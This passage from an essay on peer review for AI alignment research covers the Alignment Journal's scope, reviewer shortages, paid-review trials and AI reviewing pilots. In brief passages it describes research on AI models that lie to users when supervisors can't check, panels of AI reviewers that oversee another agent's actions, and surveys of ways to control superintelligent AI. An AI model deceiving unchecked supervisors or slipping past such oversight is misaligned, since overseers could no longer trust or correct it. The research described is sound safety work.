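The seven members of the advisory board can see everything the journal does but don't normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who works on OpenAI's safety team and won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026. Well-known advisers may help persuade outsiders to take a new journal seriously, which was Ryan's main concern, but they can't by themselves make its reviews good.

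The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, gave in-kind help. The journal and ILIAD are both legally projects of the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence, but the journal expects to become independent.

A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered to support the journal in the hope of making capability evaluations more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of real or apparent bias would outweigh the benefit. Every paper by an employee of a company that supported the journal would need a disclosure and rules to keep the paper's editor and reviewers impartial, and readers might still be suspicious. He was more open to personal donations from these companies' current or former employees.

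The journal refuses the companies' money, but their employees can still take part in editing and reviewing. Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, can handle papers, and many suitable reviewers will also have employers with a stake in the results. Excluding them all would leave the journal with too few experts, so it needs clear rules on when an editor or reviewer must step aside. In April the founders still listed a conflict-of-interest policy as an open question, and the September announcement did not include one.

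### Correctness, insight and value

The Alignment Journal accepts papers on three main criteria:

- *Correctness.* The claims must deserve belief. Proofs must be right, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, if necessary in the authors' own abstract.
- *Insight.* The paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score usually doesn't. The result need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis or a translation of ideas from another field can qualify.
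- *Value.* For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

Reviewers have to judge both whether a paper is right and whether it matters. Shah warned in 2023 that judgements of importance would only repeat old disagreements between schools of thought. The last criterion partly avoids this, because a paper needs to be valuable only to *some* researchers, even if others think it pointless. But "the most valuable thing to read now" is a very demanding standard if reviewers take it literally, and it is hard to reconcile with a modest standard for acceptance.

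If a result is hard to reproduce, that counts against the paper under both correctness and value. The editors encourage authors to share code and data but don't require it. If authors withhold something that others need, the reviewer abstract should include a warning for readers.

### Deleting the model

To decide most questions of scope, the journal also checks whether a submission makes a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors' examples include a theorem, a formal framework and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim.

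Suppose researchers find that a certain chatbot lied to its users in 12% of their tests. If the chatbot had never existed, they would have nothing to report. Now suppose they prove that any system trained in a particular way will lie whenever its supervisor can't check the answer, and use the chatbot to test whether the proof's assumptions are realistic. Without the chatbot, they would have weaker evidence for those assumptions, but the theorem would still be worth reading.

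*Logical Induction* passes easily. OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which participants in the December critique-a-thon reviewed, is a harder case. Its question is a general one, whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, but most of its evidence depends on the particular models used.

Under this test, the journal commonly desk-rejects evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. It also commonly rejects papers that present a benchmark or dataset, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. Interpretability papers are on the list if they report findings about a model's internals without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The other common desk rejections are surveys without deep synthesis and position essays without a strong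 technical or conceptual contribution.

This is a large part of current alignment research. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel noted that much of the field deals with near-term problems suited to experiments. The journal is also unlikely for now to review papers on AI governance, security engineering or how people interact with AI, because its scope depends on what its editors know.

The journal has good reasons to be this selective. Experimental papers can already go to the machine-learning conferences, and a small board can't judge every subject well. Theorems also stay relevant when new models replace old ones, while an evaluation may be out of date before a journal can review it.

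But the journal leaves out much of the work that companies and governments rely on. Companies use the evaluations in their system cards to help decide whether to release a model, and neither the journal nor conferences referee these evaluations. The safety-case papers that Feakins and colleagues criticised would probably also fall outside the journal's scope.

The boundary is somewhat unclear, because the September announcement also welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, and such studies are nearly always about particular models. The editors will presumably accept a study if it shows something general about how misalignment arises, and reject it if it only reports how often a model misbehaved. Authors can't be sure in advance how the editors will classify their study.

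### Philosophy and replications

After the founders announced the journal, one commenter asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy. The commenter thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and lacked even basic concepts, so researchers might have to publish ideas that were still unclear to them. The commenter conceded that these ideas would be especially hard to review.

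Riedel replied that the journal could review a field properly only if it had a good editor in that field. He also thought it dangerous for a new mathematical journal to publish work judged by less objective standards, since even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt it early on. Separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might help, but he thought they would be hard to get right before the journal was established. But he also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters. He suggested that supporters of philosophy compile a list of papers to show what the journal should accept.

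The commenter cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the theory Demski studied, but agreed that some of the exploratory writing they had in mind could not go in a journal.

By September the founders had settled on something close to this. The journal welcomes decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Its senior editors include the philosopher Seth Lazar. But an argument has to be precise enough to be shown wrong, so the most speculative work remains on the forums. It probably belongs there, because a referee can do little with an idea that its author can't yet state precisely.

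Another commenter asked about replications. A team member answered that the journal did not plan to accept them at first, because it wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. They suspected that replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but thought there was a strong general case for them and left the decision to the editorial board.

The September scope includes refutations of published results, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. The editors say they would like more such negative results. A replication that refutes an experiment's general claim therefore has a chance of being published, but one that supports the claim probably doesn't unless it also explains something. This makes the journal more useful for exposing mistakes than for confirming good work, and it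 does little about the lack of independent replications in Navaie's pilot.

A related suggestion was to accept experimental papers based on their design, before anyone knows the results, so that journals can't favour exciting findings. Riedel thought this bias was a smaller problem for theoretical work than for psychology or economics. He accepted that researchers may report only their successful experiments, but said a journal could prevent this only by making them register their plans in advance. This is cumbersome for exploratory research, and authors who disliked it could publish elsewhere.

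### The first four papers

The papers listed in October give some idea of how editors apply these rules. One, on delegating authorisation to AI agents, asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions if none of the reviewers shares the user's goals. Each reviewer votes for an action if it serves the reviewer's own goals better than a standard fallback. The authors show that a rule tolerating *k* disapprovals is safe exactly when the following holds after removing any *k* reviewers:

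user's utility = a non-negative combination of the remaining reviewers' utilities + a term that is never negative for a feasible action.

Suppose, for example, that the user cares only about safety, *s*. One reviewer values *s* + *m*, where *m* is money for a company, and the other values *s* − *m*. Neither is aligned with the user, but half the sum of their utilities is *s*. If both approve an action, both utilities are at least zero, so *s* is too. The guarantee fails if an action can pass despite one disapproval. An action with *s* = −1 and *m* = 2 gives the first reviewer +1 and the second −3, so it would pass with one approval and make the user worse off. The paper also includes experiments with existing models, but the theorem does not depend on them.

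*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models a system that learns an imperfect stand-in for human values and then pursues it as hard as it can. The paper identifies conditions under which the result is catastrophic even though the system passed an idealised form of alignment training. Another paper extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent contains a model of its environment, which an observer could roughly reconstruct by questioning the agent. The extension removes the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant. Both papers fit the deletion test comfortably.

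*Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* is less typical. It covers 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, from shutdown buttons to debate between AI systems, and concentrates on their limitations. Its aim is close to that of AI-Plans, but the journal reviews the criticism itself. The journal's policy is to desk-reject surveys without deep synthesis, so the editors apparently thought this one offered more than a catalogue.

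It also had the most reviewers, two of the three it needed. The paper on general agents had one of two, and the other two had none. Altogether, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed. An open invitation had not immediately produced a full set of reviewers, but some of these papers may have been new to the list, so this doesn't prove that the editors were struggling.

Riedel had hoped for first submissions in April at the earliest, and the journal began inviting them in September. His ambitious goal was to publish papers about a month after submission, though he warned that the journal would be slower at first. If reviewers have four weeks to write a report and use all of it, almost no time is left to find reviewers, discuss the paper and revise it. The journal can meet that goal only if reviewers regularly finish early.

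In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction. They said the journal would continue only if community feedback was positive and the board still thought the journal was doing good. They also said accepted papers would stay online whatever happened. The journal has not yet published a paper, so it has no turnaround times to report.

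## The shortage of reviewers, and whether pay or AI systems can relieve it

When the Alignment Journal opened to all authors, its first four papers still needed six more reviewers in total, even though the journal pays for reviews. Older journals have the same problem. *The peer review system is breaking down*, an article in The Conversation, describes a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals in which 55% called finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge. Some editors had sent 30 or more invitations to get two reviewers, and some journals now reject suitable papers because nobody will review them. Alignment research has a further difficulty because its authors can publish without any review.

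### Why forum posts go unreviewed

A review takes several hours to write, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a careful review of a forum post takes ten hours and saves each of 100 readers half an hour of working out whether to trust the post. The readers save 50 hours in total, so the review is well worth writing, but the reviewer spends ten hours and personally saves perhaps half an hour. Economists call this a public good, and volunteers usually supply too little of it. If Shah was right that public feedback takes about ten times as much work as private feedback, a busy expert has even more reason to email the author instead.

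Journals avoid this problem partly because authors need them. An author who wants a journal publication has to go through review, and may feel obliged to review for others in return. A forum author gets readers, votes and a link to cite without review. A later review may bring criticism, and few employers would notice a favourable one. So authors lose little by skipping review, and the forum has nothing to withhold from people who never review others.

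The sense of obligation to review is weakening even at journals. Editors in the Australian survey complained about authors who had just published with them but repeatedly refused to review. Many also said universities no longer count reviewing as part of an academic's workload.

AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the conference's committee nearly tripled, to over 28,000 people, and organisers under this pressure may have to use less experienced reviewers. Many of the people an alignment venue would want as reviewers are presumably already reviewing for conferences like AAAI.

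### How Distill ended

Distill, whose style ILIAD copied for its web pages, was a machine-learning journal for clear explanations and interactive diagrams. A little over a year after its formal launch, it reported more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break (*Distill Hiatus*, 2021). The journal never resumed, and its website now lists the hiatus as indefinite.

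The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing and presentation on top of their regular jobs. That is about five times as long as The Unjournal's evaluators spend on a report. The editors spent less time on later articles, but each one still took a lot of work, and they never settled how much help they owed an author.

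The work also put editors in an awkward position, because they had to accept or reject articles they had spent many hours championing. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which the editors thought would be a fair reward, but a co-author can't also be an independent judge. Because few people could make such articles, many of the best candidates were the editors themselves. Critics saw the editors' own articles as a kind of corruption, so the editors held back several that they thought readers would have valued.

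The editors had also lost hope that a journal's name would make universities take unconventional work seriously, which had been their reason for having one. After four years, they believed that open-minded institutions took such work seriously without the name and that conservative ones ignored it. This is only their impression, but it supports Ryan's doubt in 2021 that a new journal could confer much prestige.

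Editors at the Alignment Journal have less to do than Distill's editors did, because they moderate a discussion and don't have to redesign the paper. But the journal pays its reviewers and not its editors, and at Distill it was the editors who gave up. Alignment, like Distill's subject, is a small enough field that the best editors are often the best authors, so the journal will sometimes have to handle papers by members of its own board.

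Distill's editors thought most papers should be self-published, with reviewers concentrating on the important and controversial ones. When they published discussions of a disputed paper, reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" because the work mattered and readers would count it as a contribution. This is encouraging for signed reviewer abstracts and The Unjournal's approach of choosing papers by importance, but it offers little help with an obscure technical paper that might contain a serious mistake.

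### How far reviewers agree

More reviewing is only worth paying for if reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committees disagreed on about 25% of the decisions.

That disagreement looks worse from the point of view of an accepted author. Suppose there are 200 papers and each committee accepts 50. If they disagree on 50 papers, each committee rejects 25 of the 50 papers the other accepts. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 75. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but a second committee would have accepted a substantially different set of papers.

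Low agreement among referees is less of a problem for catching errors than for judging a paper's importance. A referee who finds a gap in a proof can show it to everyone else, even if another referee missed it, but disagreements about importance can't be settled this way.

People also find it hard to judge the reviews themselves. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, by Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2022. The researchers padded reviews of 200 to 300 words to between 600 and 850 with useless material, such as the reviewing instructions and the abstract of the paper under review. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either a short version or a padded one. On a seven-point scale, the short reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

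Goldberg and colleagues also compared how authors rated reviews of their own papers, using pairs of reviews that other people had rated about equally. Authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejection.

The Alignment Journal's founders suggested paying double for an excellent review, but because of these biases, an editor who did so might be paying partly for length. If the editor asked authors which reviews were excellent, the money would go to lenient reviewers. Because AI reviews tend to be long, the same biases make surveys about them hard to interpret.

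### Two trials of paying reviewers

*Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal, tried paying reviewers from September 2023 to March 2024. It alternated every two weeks between invitations that offered $250 and invitations that didn't. The journal sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer. Cotton, Alam and colleagues reported in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) that slightly more people accepted when offered money, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.20). The increase in completed reviews was clearer, from 42% of invitations to 50% (p = 0.04).

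For a pilot in the second half of 2024, the journal *Biology Open* signed contracts with reviewers in advance and promised authors a first decision within seven working days. Gorelick and Clark (2025) reported in *Fast & Fair peer review* that all 20 papers met the deadline, with an average of 4.6 working days. They compared a contract that paid £220 per paper with a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three papers. Paying per paper was better value, and in spring 2025 the journal extended per-paper payment to most new submissions. Reviewers get the £220 only if they are on time and the editor thinks the review is good enough.

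The table's figures for *Biology Open* come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* and cover papers submitted in 2025. The last two rows for *Critical Care Medicine* and the third row for *Biology Open* are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| | *Critical Care Medicine*, no offer | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, conventional | *Biology Open*, paid pool |
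|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Invitations needed per review | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

*Biology Open* also became much faster. The average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days for papers with paid reviewers and 37.7 for the others. At *Critical Care Medicine*, paid reviewers took 11 days and unpaid ones 12. The effect was larger in an earlier experiment at an economics journal, which Cotton and colleagues cite, where a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days.

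Money alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two journals. *Critical Care Medicine* offered payment to people its editors would have invited anyway. *Biology Open* invited people who had already signed up, knew the deadline and wanted the work, so many of those who would have refused were never counted. *Biology Open* also changed its editors' timetable. To isolate the effect of the £220, a trial would have to build the same pool, with the same contracts, and pay only half of its members.

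The comparison group at *Biology Open* wasn't random either. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that papers went through conventional review when the pool had no suitable expert or when another journal had passed them on. Reviewers may have been harder to find for the first kind. Gorelick is both the journal's editor-in-chief and an author of the studies, though he mentions several of these caveats.

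Paid reviews scored no worse than unpaid ones at either journal. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* gave both the same median score, 75 out of 100. At *Biology Open*, fewer of the paid reviews got low scores, and the journal accepted similar shares of papers with paid reviewers (59%) and without (61%). The *Biology Open* scores are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can lose £220 over a low score, and an editor may hesitate to do that to a colleague. In a public review posted with *Fast & Fair peer review*, readers also pointed out that the editors apparently knew which papers were in the pilot.

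Paying everyone is an expensive way to get a few more reviews. *Critical Care Medicine* paid for 206 reviews, at a cost of $51,500. At the unpaid rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175, so the journal gained roughly 31 reviews at a price of

$51,500 / 31 ≈ $1,660 per extra review.

The true figure could be far higher, since the trial was barely large enough to detect an effect. Cotton and colleagues estimated in the conference abstract *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* that the scheme would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

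*Biology Open*'s pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, or at least £2,500 for each of the 20 papers. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), only £16,820 of this went to reviewers. Most of the rest paid for staff and software, and £5,815 went to lawyers who drew up the contracts. Some of these costs won't recur, but The Unjournal's accounts also show administration costing more than refereeing.

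### What a small field could copy

A pool of contracted reviewers would suit alignment quite well. A journal that reviews 50 papers a year with two reviewers each needs 100 reviews, which 30 people could supply by writing three or four each. An editor could approach all 30 personally. The journal would know in advance how much reviewing time it had, and the reviewers would have agreed to a deadline before receiving a paper.

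The difficulty is covering enough areas of expertise. *Biology Open* recruited 80 reviewers for a pilot in only some areas of biology, and still sometimes had nobody suitable. Alignment papers draw on decision theory, statistics, computational complexity and moral philosophy, so a pool of 30 reviewers might include only two who could check a given proof, and one of them might have a conflict of interest as the author's supervisor. Editors would still have to look outside the pool for many papers, and those searches take the longest.

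It is also unclear how much a journal would need to pay an alignment expert for a review. The trials offered $250 and £220 to biologists and doctors. The Alignment Journal expects to pay several times more, but some of the people it wants work at AI companies, where even $2,000 may be little incentive. The fee probably matters more to independent researchers and PhD students. Recruiting them would still help, since they may have more time to check details, and the journal could use established researchers for the final judgement.

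Neither trial can settle the founders' worry that payment erodes goodwill, because both journals measured only what people did while the money was available. A study of whether paid reviewers later refuse to work for free would have to follow them after the payments stopped and look at what they did for other journals.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AI reviews cost far less. For AAAI's 2026 conference, Biswas and colleagues generated one for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. This took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by providing free use of its models.

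Their system converted each paper to text and examined it in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In two of the stages it could run Python code to check calculations, and in another it could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Reviewers and authors could see that the review came from an AI system. The review included no score or recommendation, and each paper still had at least two human reviewers at this point.

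Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated each review on nine criteria, from −2 to +2. The AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six, with the biggest leads in identifying technical errors (+0.67) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (+0.61). They did worse on the other three, overemphasising minor issues, containing more technical errors of their own and making more unhelpful suggestions.

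Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

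The ratings probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews somewhat. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but Goldberg and colleagues found that people rate longer reviews higher even when the extra words are useless. The AI reviews also never recommended rejection, and authors give lower ratings to reviews that do. This may partly explain why authors preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than reviewers and committee members did. But authors of accepted papers also found the AI reviews more thorough than the human ones, so resentment can't be the whole explanation. The survey was also voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it.

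A rating for catching technical errors doesn't show that the errors were real, so Biswas and colleagues tested the system more directly. They used a language model to plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference, making 783 altered versions. The system found 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a single request to a language model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%). Its significance stage had detected 53% of the latter, but the final review left some of them out.

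The test measured how many planted errors the system found but not how many false ones it reported, so a reviewer who objected to everything would score perfectly. Human reviewers did not take the same test. One language model planted the errors and another judged whether each review had identified them, so the results may not carry over to the mistakes researchers make on their own.

In alignment research, an AI system that checks calculations for $1 would do some of the detailed work that Shah found lacking on the forums. But its record on conference papers, which mostly report experiments, is little evidence of how well it would review conceptual work, where the usual mistake is a definition that doesn't capture what the author meant.

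### AI feedback on human reviews

In 2025, ICLR's organisers used AI to help human reviewers improve their reviews. Thakkar and colleagues built a system that read a new review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received private suggestions, which they could ignore. The system cost about 50 cents a review.

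Unlike the AAAI pilot, this was a proper randomised trial. Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, but only 18,946 received it, since some reviews didn't need any and some of the feedback failed automatic checks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version had been revised preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases.

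Those 100 cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they are not evidence about the 73% of reviewers who changed nothing. The revised reviews in the trial were also 80 words longer on average, and the two judges may have shared the usual preference for longer reviews. Reviewers used fewer than one in five suggestions.

The published examples include both more and less helpful results. One reviewer objected that a theorem relied on a strong assumption and, after the feedback, cited two earlier papers that had managed without it, which gave the authors something to work on. Another complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system offered two example questions to make the comment useful, and the reviewer copied them into the review word for word. A third asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that the paper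 already reported this, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

Feedback made the later exchanges slightly longer, by about 6% for authors' replies. The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of a clear effect on acceptance is reasonable for a tool meant to help reviewers express themselves. Organisers can probably use such a tool without much risk to their decisions, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviewers they need.

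### Do AI ratings match human ones?

The Unjournal has compared its evaluators' ratings with those of five AI models, although it doesn't use the models in its evaluations. The Alignment Journal's team summarised the early results, which cover only about 33 to 45 papers. The overall ratings from the strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with human ratings about as well as two humans' ratings agreed with each other. Older and smaller models did much worse.

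Matching the level of agreement between two experts is a lower standard than it sounds, because if the experts often disagree about a paper, a model can meet that standard and still be wrong about much of the paper. The sample is also too small to rule out that the models are noticeably better or worse than a second human. The papers are mostly in economics and related subjects, where a model has many published examples to learn from. The Unjournal discourages evaluators from using AI for overall ratings and encourages them to use it for checks that would take too long by hand.

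Others are already using AI ratings on a much larger scale. The company behind the reviewing tool QED scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity, according to The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*. Scores were higher for preprints later published in higher-ranked journals. The company did this analysis itself, and it tested the tool against journal rank, which depends on the human reviewers the tool is meant to improve on. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist outside the company, thought the score could be an interesting proxy for quality but warned against using it to judge careers.

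### The Alignment Journal's tools

The Alignment Journal's team wants to build tools that authors and reviewers couldn't easily replicate with a chatbot, and its first priority is a tool for finding reviewers. Many existing programs suggest reviewers based on who cites whom, so they miss the link between two groups that study the same problem under different names and never cite each other. A language model might find that link, and an editor can quickly dismiss any bad suggestions.

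This could directly ease the shortage, because alignment needs mathematicians and philosophers who have never visited its forums. The journal's team has only anecdotal reports that the suggestions are good. The people suggested also have to agree to review, and for many journals getting that agreement is harder than finding reviewers.

Their second priority is to help editors with the first reading of a submission. The system would look for problems that an editor can confirm quickly, such as a mathematical mistake in a particular paragraph. If it proves reliable, it could later return flawed papers automatically to their authors, who could resubmit after stating that they had considered the criticism and fixed whatever was valid. This would spare reviewers from reading papers that aren't ready, but every false alarm would waste an author's time, so the team wants the system to work well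 as advice to editors first.

The third is to give reviewers an AI report on the paper from a specialised service such as Refine, at about $30 per report. The team thinks a better report might be worth the price, but knows of no independent comparison of these services with each other or with human reviewers.

Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, because reading another opinion first could pull their judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. Editors invite two reviewers partly because each may notice something the other misses. If both start from the same AI report, they may discuss the problems it lists and overlook the same omission, and an editor could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. For the same reason, many journals hide human reviewers' reports from one another until everyone has finished. The team admits that the delay may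 waste some time, since a reviewer may learn too late of an issue they would have liked to examine.

The rule has a gap, because reviewers may use their own AI tools from the start as long as they disclose it. Two reviewers who ask similar models for a list of flaws could be anchored to much the same report before the journal shows them anything. If the author also checked the paper with one of those models, any flaws the model misses would still be in the paper. ICML's 2026 policy was stricter and let authors and reviewers choose between no use of language models and use only for understanding papers and polishing text. The Alignment Journal's team thinks a ban is impossible to enforce and would rather make reviewers responsible for whatever they submit.

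In the longer term, the journal's team is interested in a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu to have an AI system settle disputes between authors and reviewers. The idea is that following an argument between two informed people is easier than writing a review, which in turn is easier than writing the paper. A model might therefore be able to settle disputes competently before it can write good reviews. Allen-Zhu and Xu tried this on a real paper that ICLR had rejected. Their proposal resembles AI safety via debate, which Shah had used as a comparison for human reviewers. The team expects AI arbitration to work better for questions of fact than for questions of importance, which often depend on taste that experts can't put into words.

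### Research written by AI systems

AI systems also add to the work that needs reviewing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each got two reviewers who spent as long as The Unjournal's evaluators do, the reviews would take

722 × 2 × 9.6 ≈ 13,900 hours,

or almost seven years of full-time work for one person. Mathematics referees often need much longer. At AAAI's prices, an AI review of each would cost no more than $722 in total.

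Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so referees don't need to look for gaps in those proofs. A referee would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text and decide whether the result is interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so a referee would need to check the reasoning in those as well.

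Alignment can use this approach for theorems, such as those in the Alignment Journal's first papers. It is less useful for deciding whether a theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems. Herrmann's warnings about Demski's decision theory paper all concerned that fit, so a computer could have verified every line of the proofs without identifying any of those issues.

AI systems can also produce experimental papers faster than people can judge them. Alignment Journal staff have asked whether anyone gets value from *Mirror*, a journal of interpretability research that language models conduct and write from start to finish. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a small test of such work, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work and let the agents do all the engineering. The original authors judged the two results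 and rejected both.

Two cases can't show how often AI research fails, and newer models may do better. But the test had unusually good referees, because the authors had worked on the same questions. They knew the pitfalls and had a reason to care about the answer. An editor who received the same two papers from strangers would have had to find people with that knowledge and persuade them to spend a day or more reviewing work that may have taken the agents very little time to produce.
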